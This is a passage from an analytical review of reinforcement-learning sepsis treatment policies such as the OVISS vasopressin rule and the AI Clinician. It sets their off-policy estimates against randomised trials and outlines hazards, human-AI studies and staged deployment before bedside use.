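Confidence intervals should cover every source of chance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared its model with clinicians on 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients, using weighted importance sampling (WIS) and 10,000 random resamples. That many resamples make the interval stable, but if 30 patients carried most of the weight, every resample would draw on the same 30. The interval in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis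 Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* comes from 500 resamples with the fitted models held fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them. Repeating the training with new seeds and new samples of patients would include that uncertainty.

It also helps to compare methods that fail in different ways. That study treats agreement between its doubly robust estimate and FQE as more informative than either alone. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* sets an advance limit of 0.02 on the difference between the two methods' estimates of the improvement. The estimates failed this check with the ordinary reward, differing by 0.055, but passed with a reward adjusted for confounding, differing by 0.007. Disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but two methods can also agree because they use the same faulty records.

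No estimator can correct the errors introduced by four-hour averaging or evaluate a treatment that clinicians never gave. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the field's core problem is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures, while the weights and predictions both assume that it captures them fully.

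Nanayakkara and colleagues decided not to use off-policy evaluation for their sepsis policy, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score well under it.

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements the recorded outcomes with annotations of what would probably have happened under other treatments. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients per dataset and ideal annotations, the effective sample size was 994 and the estimated ranking of policies almost matched the true one (rank correlation 0.995). Real annotations would have to come from clinicians, who don't know how a patient would have responded to a dose they never received.

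## What randomised trials say about the learned recommendations

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment cannot bias the comparison. The trials closest to the learned policies compare fixed strategies. One tests when to add vasopressin, the decision the OVISS study tried to improve. Two others test whether patients do better with less fluid and earlier vasopressors, as the AI Clinician's developers proposed.

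### How OVISS decides when to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, reduced the problem to whether to start vasopressin or wait, a choice made every hour for patients in septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. Their program does not set the dose or the stopping time.

The team trained the program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals across the United States. Each patient's data began an hour after the onset of shock and ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached 120 hours. The program's inputs were background information, such as age and long-term illness, and 14 measurements updated every hour, including the current norepinephrine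 dose and the time since shock began.

According to *OVISS*, on the appraisal site The Bottom Line, the program learned by fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning. It can choose an action that clinicians never took in similar patients, and the team added no penalty to discourage this.

The reward gives 1 point for each hour alive, subtracts 20 points for death in hospital, and adds bonuses for short-term improvement. The Bottom Line objects that the bonuses count some improvements more than once. If a patient's SOFA score falls at noon and stays down, the fall is within six hours of each of the six preceding hourly steps. At 3 points a step, that one improvement could add 18 points, nearly as much as the penalty for death subtracts.

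With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a death at hour 120 lowers the return from the first hour by about 6 points instead of 20.

### What the rule would have done

In the patients from the 227 other hospitals, the rule started vasopressin far more often than clinicians did.

| At the start of vasopressin | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who start it | 31% | 87% |
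| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 (1–14) | 4 (1–8) |
| SOFA score | 9 (6–12) | 7 (5–10) |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 (1.8–6.8) | 2.5 (1.7–4.9) |

All rows except the first give medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets. The two columns describe different patients. The rule's median dose is calculated from a group that includes thousands of patients who never received vasopressin, many of them less ill, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.20 does not show how much sooner the rule would have treated the same patient.

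The rule's recommendations also varied less between hospitals than clinicians' decisions did. In Boston, clinicians started vasopressin in 48% of patients, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.28. In the Pittsburgh hospital system, they started it in 24%, at a median dose of 0.60. The rule recommended starting it in 87% of patients in both places, at median doses of 0.16 in Boston and 0.20 in Pittsburgh.

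The woman with pneumonia, on norepinephrine at 0.20 with a lactate of 4, is close to the rule's typical patient. But the rule has no threshold at 0.20, and it also depends on her other measurements. The four measurements that most influenced its advice were time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate.

### Higher reward and lower mortality

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated by weighted importance sampling that the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the held-out patients from the Californian hospitals, the gain was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The team also reported separate gains for mortality, blood pressure, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. These five gains add up to 149, so they cannot simply be parts of the 31, and none of them converts directly into deaths avoided.

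The second evaluation used recorded deaths. The team labelled each hour of a patient's stay by whether the clinician's action matched the rule's. They weighted the hours to adjust for recorded differences between patients, then compared the odds of death. The odds were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

Because few patients die in any one hour, an hourly odds ratio is close to a ratio of death rates. If 40% of patients would die when care never matched the rule, an hourly death rate 19% lower throughout would reduce mortality to about 34% (1 − 0.6^0.81). An effect that large would make the timing of vasopressin one of the most important decisions in septic shock. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest, citing pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk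 of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04).

The result for kidney support is even harder to believe. Care that matched the rule had an odds ratio of 0.47 (0.46 to 0.49) for starting dialysis or a similar treatment, although earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found little improvement in kidney function. The interval is also surprisingly narrow. About 1,900 of the external patients received kidney support at any point, which would ordinarily give an interval at least as wide as 0.43 to 0.51.

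Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose clinicians also started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule recommended. The Bottom Line warns that the few patients whose treatment matched the rule can therefore strongly influence the result, although the team capped their weights.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simple rules:

- start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4
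- start it when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min
- start it when MAP is below 65 at least 12 hours after the onset of shock

All three rules did significantly worse than clinicians. Murray and colleagues think these rules start treatment too late to be a useful comparison, and suggest starting at a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 or six hours from onset. Without a simple early rule for comparison, the study could not show whether the program had learned something about individual patients or only to start sooner.

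The mortality result also depended on design choices. It lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). This is a severe test, because discounting by 0.95 per hour gives almost no weight to a death five days away. The result with two-hour steps is more worrying, since a real benefit from vasopressin should not depend on whether researchers divide the records into one-hour or two-hour steps.

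### What the E-value of 1.46 means

Some clinicians' reasons for waiting are missing from the data. The OVISS team therefore calculated an E-value, which is the smallest strength a hidden factor would need in order to explain away a result. The factor would need this strength in two relationships, one with the treatment and one with the outcome, beyond everything the analysis already adjusts for. The formula, which VanderWeele and Ding published in 2017, is:

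E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. For OVISS, the square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and inverting it gives 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to no effect, 0.91, gives 1.27.

A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole estimate if it were linked to both matching care and death by risk ratios of 1.46. A factor with a weaker link to one would need a stronger link to the other. To create a false benefit, the factor must make matching care more likely and death less likely, or the reverse. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a factor that makes both more likely, which would hide a benefit.

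Orders that limit treatment fit this description. Clinicians who have agreed not to escalate care will rarely add vasopressin, so their decisions differ from a rule that gives it to 87% of patients. The invented example below assumes that vasopressin has no effect and that mortality is 90% among patients with such an order and 30% among the rest.

| Per 1,000 patients | Care matched the rule | Care differed |
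|---|---|---|
| Patients with a treatment limit | 100 | 180 |
| Deaths among them | 90 | 162 |
| Deaths among the other patients | 270 | 246 |
| All deaths | 360 | 408 |

In this example, an imbalance in treatment limits of only 18% against 10% gives an odds ratio of 0.82, almost the same as in OVISS. This does not show that treatment limits produced the OVISS result. Murray and colleagues list other missing factors, including the choice of antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the results.

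The team ran further checks for hidden bias. When they added hospital and unit features to the Pittsburgh analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). They also tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd rather than an even hour, which it should not be. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). Chance could explain this result, but the interval is too wide to rule out a bias large enough to matter.

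In the last check, they evaluated a policy of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. They treated this as a sham exposure, expecting no association with mortality, and found an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). So even in the OVISS data, giving vasopressin early to all patients showed no benefit.

### VASSPR: starting at 0.1 or at 0.4

When OVISS appeared, no randomised trial had identified the norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* gives this gap as one reason the guidelines are vague. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) trial has since tested two such doses. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) published its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* almost a year before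 the results.

The trial randomised hospitals instead of patients. Thirteen Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho took part from February 2024 to July 2025. Each began with one of two recommended strategies and alternated between them monthly. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a database that rates how closely trials resemble ordinary care, describes the strategies. Hospitals advised adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine equivalent of the other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min in lower-threshold months or 0.4 µg/kg/min in higher-threshold months. The vasopressin dose was 1.8 units an hour under both strategies, and clinicians could depart from the advice for any patient.

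Monthly switching lets researchers compare each hospital with itself, so a hospital with better staffing contributes patients to both arms of the trial. It also suits a decision that depends on local habit, because everyone in the unit follows the same advice at the same time.

How much the strategies change a patient's treatment depends on how ill the patient becomes. If clinicians follow the advice, there are three possibilities.

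| Highest dose the patient needs | Lower-threshold month | Higher-threshold month |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | No vasopressin | No vasopressin |
| 0.1 to under 0.4 | Vasopressin | No vasopressin |
| 0.4 or more | Vasopressin from 0.1 | Vasopressin from 0.4 |

The woman with pneumonia, whose dose is 0.20, would receive vasopressin now in a month with the lower threshold, but in a month with the higher threshold she would receive it only if her dose doubled.

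The planned sample was 2,050 adults, but the trial eventually included 3,959. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days, in or out of hospital. *JAMA* published the results in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported then that survival, length of stay and measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the strategies. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no advantage from the earlier start.

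Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold. The increase is physiologically plausible, since vasopressin tightens blood vessels without strengthening the heart, but the investigators found that it did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding a costly infusion that the patient may not need.

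A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest effect. If 28-day mortality were about 30%, a simple comparison of two groups of 1,980 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 percentage points, although differences between hospitals and months could change that margin. An odds ratio of 0.81 for the whole strategy would lower mortality from 30% to about 26%, which a trial of this size would probably detect. But if the advice changed treatment for only half of the patients, the same benefit in those patients would lower overall mortality by about 2 points, which the trial could easily miss.

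### Does VASSPR refute the OVISS rule?

VASSPR tested fixed thresholds, not the OVISS rule. Clinicians could apply either strategy without knowing the patient's SOFA score or lactate. The trial can therefore refute the claim that starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose substantially lowers mortality across patients in general, but it cannot show what would happen if the timing depended on each patient's condition.

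A fixed threshold may help some patients and harm others, so the rule could still lower mortality even if starting early in everyone does not. In a hypothetical example, an early start lowers mortality from 30% to 24% in half of patients and raises it from 30% to 36% in the other half. Overall mortality would be 30% whether everyone started early or late, but 27% if a rule gave early starts only to the patients who benefit. The OVISS team also found no benefit from starting at two hours in everyone, which is consistent with this possibility.

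The doses at which the rule started vasopressin also varied widely. A quarter of its patients were below 0.08, under VASSPR's lower threshold, and a quarter were above 0.45, over the higher one. However, a high dose at the start does not always mean the rule delayed vasopressin. A patient may already need 0.6 when the data begin, so the rule can start vasopressin in the first hour and still start it at 0.6.

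The rule's low selectivity counts against it. It gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, half of them within four hours. For most patients, it moves treatment in the same direction as VASSPR's lower threshold. The trial's two thresholds are also further apart than the median doses of the rule and the clinicians. If most of the OVISS benefit came from starting sooner and more often, VASSPR should have shown some of it. Any other benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour for each patient, or from withholding the drug from the other 13%. The Bottom Line notes that the program had no heart ultrasound findings, so it may have had little ability to recognise the patients whom vasopressin could push into cardiogenic shock.

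VASSPR also provides a test of the observational methods. The emulated trial in MIMIC-IV and eICU estimated that starting vasopressin within three hours, rather than after three to six, lowered mortality by 5.5 percentage points. That comparison began at a norepinephrine equivalent of 0.25, so it does not match VASSPR's exactly, but such a large effect from a short delay is hard to reconcile with VASSPR's results. The observational study that Rimawi discusses found no such effect, which is more consistent with VASSPR.

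The VASSPR trial did not support the simplest explanation for the OVISS odds ratio, which makes that ratio less credible as an estimate of benefit. There is no randomised evidence for or against the remaining explanation, a benefit from individual timing. The trial also does not show that adding vasopressin is useless, since both of its strategies use vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.4.

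### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Two large trials have tested strategies similar to the general shift from fluid to vasopressors that the AI Clinician's developers proposed.

The American CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, randomised 1,563 adults whose infection had caused low blood pressure that persisted after at least a litre of fluid. One group received restricted fluid, with vasopressors as the first response to low pressure, while the other received more fluid, with vasopressors in reserve. Over the 24-hour protocol, the restricted group received about 2.1 litres less fluid, and more of its patients received vasopressors, which were started sooner and continued for longer.

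By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group had died before going home, against 14.9% of the other group, a difference of −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −4.4 to 2.6). The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm from the general strategy in patients like these, but not with a benefit of much more than 4 points.

ARISE FLUIDS, published in 2026, studied 1,000 adults who arrived at emergency departments in septic shock. It assigned 499 to early vasopressors with restricted fluid and 501 to more fluid with later vasopressors, for at least 6 and up to 24 hours. The main outcome was the number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90, which falls with both deaths and long stays. The trial did not establish that early vasopressors were better.

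Clinicians who reviewed the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal disagreed that the two strategies are interchangeable. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 5.0% of the fluid group and 0.6% of the vasopressor group, or about 25 patients against 3, but this did not increase the need for ventilation. Deaths by day 28 and day 90 were more common in the vasopressor group, though not significantly. One reviewer thinks the main outcome hides this difference, and another thinks early fluid may offer a substantially better chance of survival. The evidence doesn't establish the second view, since chance could explain the difference in deaths, but it also doesn't support the opposite claim that less fluid and earlier vasopressors save lives.

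Neither trial reproduces the AI Clinician's decisions.

| | AI Clinician | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | In intensive care with sepsis; most never received a vasopressor | Low blood pressure after initial fluid | Septic shock in the emergency department |
| Period | 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after | First 24 hours after randomisation | 6 to 24 hours after randomisation |
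| How treatment is set | A new choice every four hours | One strategy, with clinical judgement | One strategy, with clinical judgement |

The policy also controls fluid on the second and third days, when excess fluid has built up and both trial protocols have ended. Restricting fluid then might be right even if early restriction makes no difference. As with vasopressin, a strategy with no average effect could still help some patients if a program selected them well.

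Because of these differences, the trial evidence cannot refute the individual policy, but it can still count against the general proposal to shift from fluid to vasopressors. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage over clinicians was equivalent to a reduction in mortality of about 14 percentage points. If the general shift produced much of that gain, CLOVERS should have shown a clear benefit, and it did not. The gain must therefore come mostly from individual choices that no trial has tested, or from errors in the estimate.

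### A trial of the rule itself

A direct test of a learned rule requires a way to deliver its advice at the right moment and to randomise patients without disrupting their care. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic shows how to do this, using decision support inside Epic, the hospital's electronic record system, to randomise patients in one medical intensive care unit to earlier or standard vasopressin. Planned enrolment is 300, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*.

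When a patient's norepinephrine dose reaches the assigned range, a prompt in the record suggests starting vasopressin. According to Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, the ranges are 10–20 µg a minute for the early group and 20–35 for the standard group. For a 70 kg patient, these are about 0.14–0.29 and 0.29–0.50 µg/kg/min. The woman with pneumonia is on 14 µg a minute, so her clinician would see a prompt now if she were in the early group.

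The pilot tests whether prompts can make treatment differ between the two groups, which researchers need to know before they pay for a trial large enough to measure an effect on deaths. Its main outcome is the dose of norepinephrine, or its equivalent, at which vasopressin starts. The registry copy at Syfrah lists the first enrolment in April 2025 and completion in May 2026. The pilot does not test a learned rule, but researchers could use one in place of the pilot's dose ranges.

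In such a trial, the computer would use live data to calculate the rule's advice for each eligible patient every hour. Researchers would fix the rule beforehand so that all advice came from the same version. A prompt would appear when the rule first recommended vasopressin, and the clinician could accept or reject the recommendation. The record would store the time of the prompt, the clinician's response and any reason for refusal, such as a limit on treatment.

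In a trial that compared the OVISS rule only with usual care, the rule group would receive far more vasopressin, so a difference in deaths could come from the extra drug rather than from individual timing. A third group could receive prompts at a fixed norepinephrine dose, chosen so that about as many patients start vasopressin, at about the same time, as under the rule. If patients did better under the rule than in this group, individual timing would be the likely reason. If both groups did equally well, hospitals could prompt at the fixed dose instead of using the program.

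Comparing two active strategies requires many patients, because their advice will often coincide. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are mortality in the two groups. The table assumes 30% mortality in the comparison group.

| Mortality with the rule | Patients needed in two groups |
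|---|---|
| 26% | About 3,900 |
| 27% | About 7,100 |
| 28.5% | About 28,800 |

The last row shows what happens if the rule saves 3 lives per 100 among patients whose treatment it changes, but changes treatment for only half of them. Researchers can avoid most of the resulting increase in sample size by waiting until the rule and the fixed threshold first disagree about a patient, then randomising that patient to follow one or the other. The trial would then need to monitor about 14,200 patients and randomise about 7,100 of them. It would measure the effect only in patients for whom the two strategies differ, who are also the patients for whom a hospital must choose between them.

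If a trial randomises individual patients, a clinician who sees the rule's prompts for one patient may start vasopressin earlier for the next, even if that patient is in the comparison group. This would make treatment in the groups more alike and could hide a benefit. Hospitals could reduce this problem by switching strategies each month, as in VASSPR, but they would need more patients, because patients in the same hospital and month tend to resemble each other.

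The main outcome should be death by a fixed day, such as day 28 or 90, rather than the reward used to train the program. Heart function is an essential safety measure because of VASSPR's finding on cardiogenic shock, and researchers should also track abnormal heart rhythms and loss of blood flow to the fingers, toes and gut. They should analyse patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even when clinicians rejected the program's advice. If they compared only patients whose clinicians accepted the advice, the clinicians' unrecorded reasons for accepting it would bias the result again.

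## What must be shown before a policy is used at the bedside

A policy that lowers average mortality in a randomised trial may still recommend a dangerous dose for a particular patient. Before anyone acts on its advice, the developers and the hospital need to work out how the policy could cause harm and find a test or a limit for each hazard. They also need to know how doctors will respond to good and bad advice.

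### Five hazards

The table applies five hazards to the woman with pneumonia, who is on norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min with a MAP of 57.

| Hazard | Example | Test before use | Limit during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dose change | The recommended dose goes from 0.20 to 0.90 in one step | Replay past stays and count large jumps | Cap the change in a given time |
| Wrong or stale reading | Her pressure sensor sits 10 cm too high, so a true MAP of 64 reads as 57 | Feed the program wrong and delayed data | No advice if a key reading is old or conflicts with another |
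| Unusual patient | She also has severe heart failure | Count similar patients in the training records | No advice where there were few |
| Changed drug practice | Her hospital now adds vasopressin earlier than the hospital in the records did | Test on recent local records | Repeat the test whenever practice changes |
| MAP target met at the cost of blood flow | Her MAP reaches 65, but her hands turn cold and her lactate rises | Report lactate, urine output and heart function separately | Call a clinician if the dose rises and lactate does not fall |

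To illustrate the last hazard, suppose norepinephrine raises the resistance of the woman's vessels by 30%, and her heart pumps 12% less blood because of the added resistance. Her MAP, roughly output times resistance, rises from 57 to 65 (57 × 1.30 × 0.88), so she reaches her target with less blood flow than before. A reward based on MAP would score this as a success.

Advice can also be wrong even when every reading is correct, because the record is incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which hospitals cannot record electronically. The program may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

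Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. They point out that learning programs recommend a dose from the patient's current state alone, so the new dose does not depend on the previous one. Suppose a program scores a dose of 0.15 µg/kg/min at 61 points and a dose of 0.90 at 60, and four hours later the scores have swapped. It would then recommend six times the previous dose for an expected gain of one point.

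Adding the current dose to the state tells the program where the patient is starting from, but does not prevent a jump. Researchers can subtract a penalty for large changes from the reward, or impose a fixed cap:

|d_t − d_t−1| ≤ δ

Here d_t is the dose at step t and δ is the largest change allowed per step. The cap has to suit the length of the step. With δ at 0.1 and four-hour steps, going from 0.15 to 0.90 would take 32 hours, which is far too slow if the patient is collapsing. The cap should therefore apply only to the program, and the clinician should be free to exceed it.

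### Hazardous decisions by clinicians and the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four decisions that are probably dangerous: giving too little or too much fluid, and giving too little or too much vasopressor. They counted how often clinicians had made these decisions across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart. CVP is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but it is the best one in the data.

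| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | 661 | 54% |
| Over 240 mL of fluid an hour | MAP 75 or above, over 10 litres accumulated, CVP 15 or above | 9,409 | 37% |

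The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option significantly less often than clinicians in three of the four situations. In the fourth, withholding fluid at low pressure, the difference could be due to chance. Because doctors have no agreed cut-offs for low and high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

The researchers then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician in the records had made one of the four decisions. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

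| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Reduction from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | — |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12% |

The retrained policy used more low-dose vasopressor, probably to treat low blood pressure that the original policy had left untreated. But it still made almost 19,000 decisions that its developers had defined as hazardous. The penalty removed only about one in 17 of the original policy's hazardous decisions.

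*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns against relying on large negative rewards for absolute clinical exclusions, because a program can accept the penalty in exchange for other gains. The AI Clinician's 750 patient groups may add to the problem, because the policy has to treat everyone in a group alike. A group with an average MAP of 65 could include patients below 55. A separate check on each patient's actual MAP would catch them.

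An absolute ban on large vasopressor doses can also be wrong. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need an abnormally high blood pressure, so a large dose may be deliberate. When a policy's advice meets the definition of a hazard, withholding it and alerting the clinician is safer than automatically substituting another dose.

The study measured hazardous decisions rather than injuries to patients. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, perhaps because those patients were otherwise well. Other untreated patients were probably near the end of life, despite the team's attempt to exclude them. Patients left on high doses despite high blood pressure tended to be sicker, and the team suspects that some of those doses were oversights. Reducing the number of hazardous decisions therefore may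 not reduce harm by as much.

Festor and colleagues also conclude that retraining with a safety penalty hardly reduced performance. The estimated value was 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. If survival still counted as +100 and death as −100, a score of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, but fewer than one in five did. A score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy. Estimates this far from the recorded outcomes cannot show how much the penalty reduced performance.

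### How doctors respond to a recommended dose

When a doctor can accept, change or ignore a program's advice, the patient's treatment depends on both the doctor and the program. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), measured their combined effect on prescribing with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour in 16 written cases, the first four of them for practice.

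Doctors saw some cases with patient data alone. In others they also saw the range of doses that clinicians in the Boston records had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the patient group the program had assigned the case to. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the team could compare their doses.

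| Information added to the patient data | Average difference in fluid (mL an hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A difference of 0.05 is a quarter of what the woman with pneumonia is receiving. Only the differences with AI advice were statistically significant, but 0.05 compared with 0.04 is weak evidence that doctors trust a program more than their peers. The explanation had no substantial effect. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the advice more closely. Several said that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

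The advice also changed how much doctors' prescriptions varied. They varied less when the recommended dose was lower than doctors would otherwise have given, and more when it was higher. Komorowski and colleagues had hoped that the AI Clinician would reduce the wide variation in practice. Since it usually recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians give, it might reduce the variation in fluid doses but increase it in vasopressor doses.

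In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors each treat six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a member of the research team playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the dosing advice the doctors received. Because nobody knows the right dose for these cases, the experiment could not show whether the advice improved the prescriptions, so the researchers made it deliberately unsafe for two of the six patients by recommending an extreme dose. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

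One study asked doctors whether they would stop a recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead.

Even doctors who would stop a recommended dose may be influenced by it. Vasopressor prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, so access to a senior colleague is an important safeguard. Junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. When the nurse argued for following the unsafe advice, two doctors, both junior, gave in.

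Doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at the advice screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. An on-screen explanation is therefore a poor safeguard against an unsafe dose.

Doctors on a real ward may not match these rates, because in the study a third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively, and they had no time pressure. If a hospital's program gave 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, then at the same rates doctors would let through three or four unsafe doses and stop about 280 safe ones.

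Some of those 280 refusals may have been right. "Safe" in the experiment meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a doctor may have had a good reason to prefer another. If the policy is no better than current practice, patients are no worse off when doctors refuse its recommendations. Hospitals should therefore ask independent clinicians to judge a sample of both refusals and acceptances, without knowing what the treating doctor did, because counting only refusals would make uncritical acceptance look like success.

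### From records to routine use

A hospital should not take a dosing policy straight from records to patients. Festor and colleagues report that an alert system for kidney injury performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use. Introducing a policy in stages exposes patients to it only after it has passed the tests that can be done without them.

| Stage | Who acts on the advice | What it tests | Reason to stop |
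|---|---|---|---|
| Local revalidation | Nobody | Performance on the hospital's own recent records | Few similar patients, or wrong drug names or units |
| Silent running | Nobody | Live data, delays, missing readings and hazardous advice | Frequent failures or any unexplained extreme dose |
| Clinician review | Nobody | Whether off-duty specialists find the advice reasonable | Repeated advice they consider dangerous |
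| Supervised use | Senior doctors, case by case | Workload, acceptance, refusal and errors | Harm, or doctors accepting unsafe doses |
| Randomised trial | Doctors in the advice group | Deaths and side effects | A limit fixed in advance by an independent committee |
| Monitoring | All trained staff | Whether the benefit lasts | Loss of data quality, unexplained dose changes or harm |

Local revalidation matters because the AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Clinicians reviewing the advice also need a display that shows it alongside the patient's history. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes one such tool, the AI Clinician Explorer.

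Silent running can reveal hazardous advice but cannot rule it out. If a policy gives no hazardous advice for any of 15 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 18% of patients. With 64 patients the limit is about 5%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. Silent running also tests the policy only on patients whom clinicians are treating in their own way. Once clinicians follow the advice, patients may reach combinations of doses and measurements that were rare in the data used to train and test the policy.

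Monitoring deaths will not catch most problems in time. In a hospital that treats 500 patients with septic shock a year, of whom 30% die, the margin of error on a year's mortality is about 4 percentage points. A policy that caused 3 extra deaths per 100 patients could go unnoticed for years. The hospital also needs to monitor measures that change sooner, such as the doses recommended, how often doctors override them, how many readings are missing, and whether any of these differ between groups of patients.

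The stopping rule should specify who can switch the program off, and staff should practise working without it. Retraining produces a new policy, which must go through the earlier stages again. Records made after the program is introduced include doses that it influenced, so a new version trained on them would partly learn from the old version's advice.

### How far the AI Clinician and OVISS have gone

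The AI Clinician has reached silent running, in which the system runs without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a British research summary, records a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 for a study in two London hospital trusts. The developers planned to start with silent running and then show doctors the advice in a second stage.

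ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists a planned enrolment of 15 patients and the team's estimate that the system could lower mortality by a relative 10%. If 16.4% of patients die in hospital, as in the AI Clinician's American test data, that reduction would be 1.6 percentage points, far below the roughly 14 points implied by the values published in 2018. A trial would need about 15,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point reduction.

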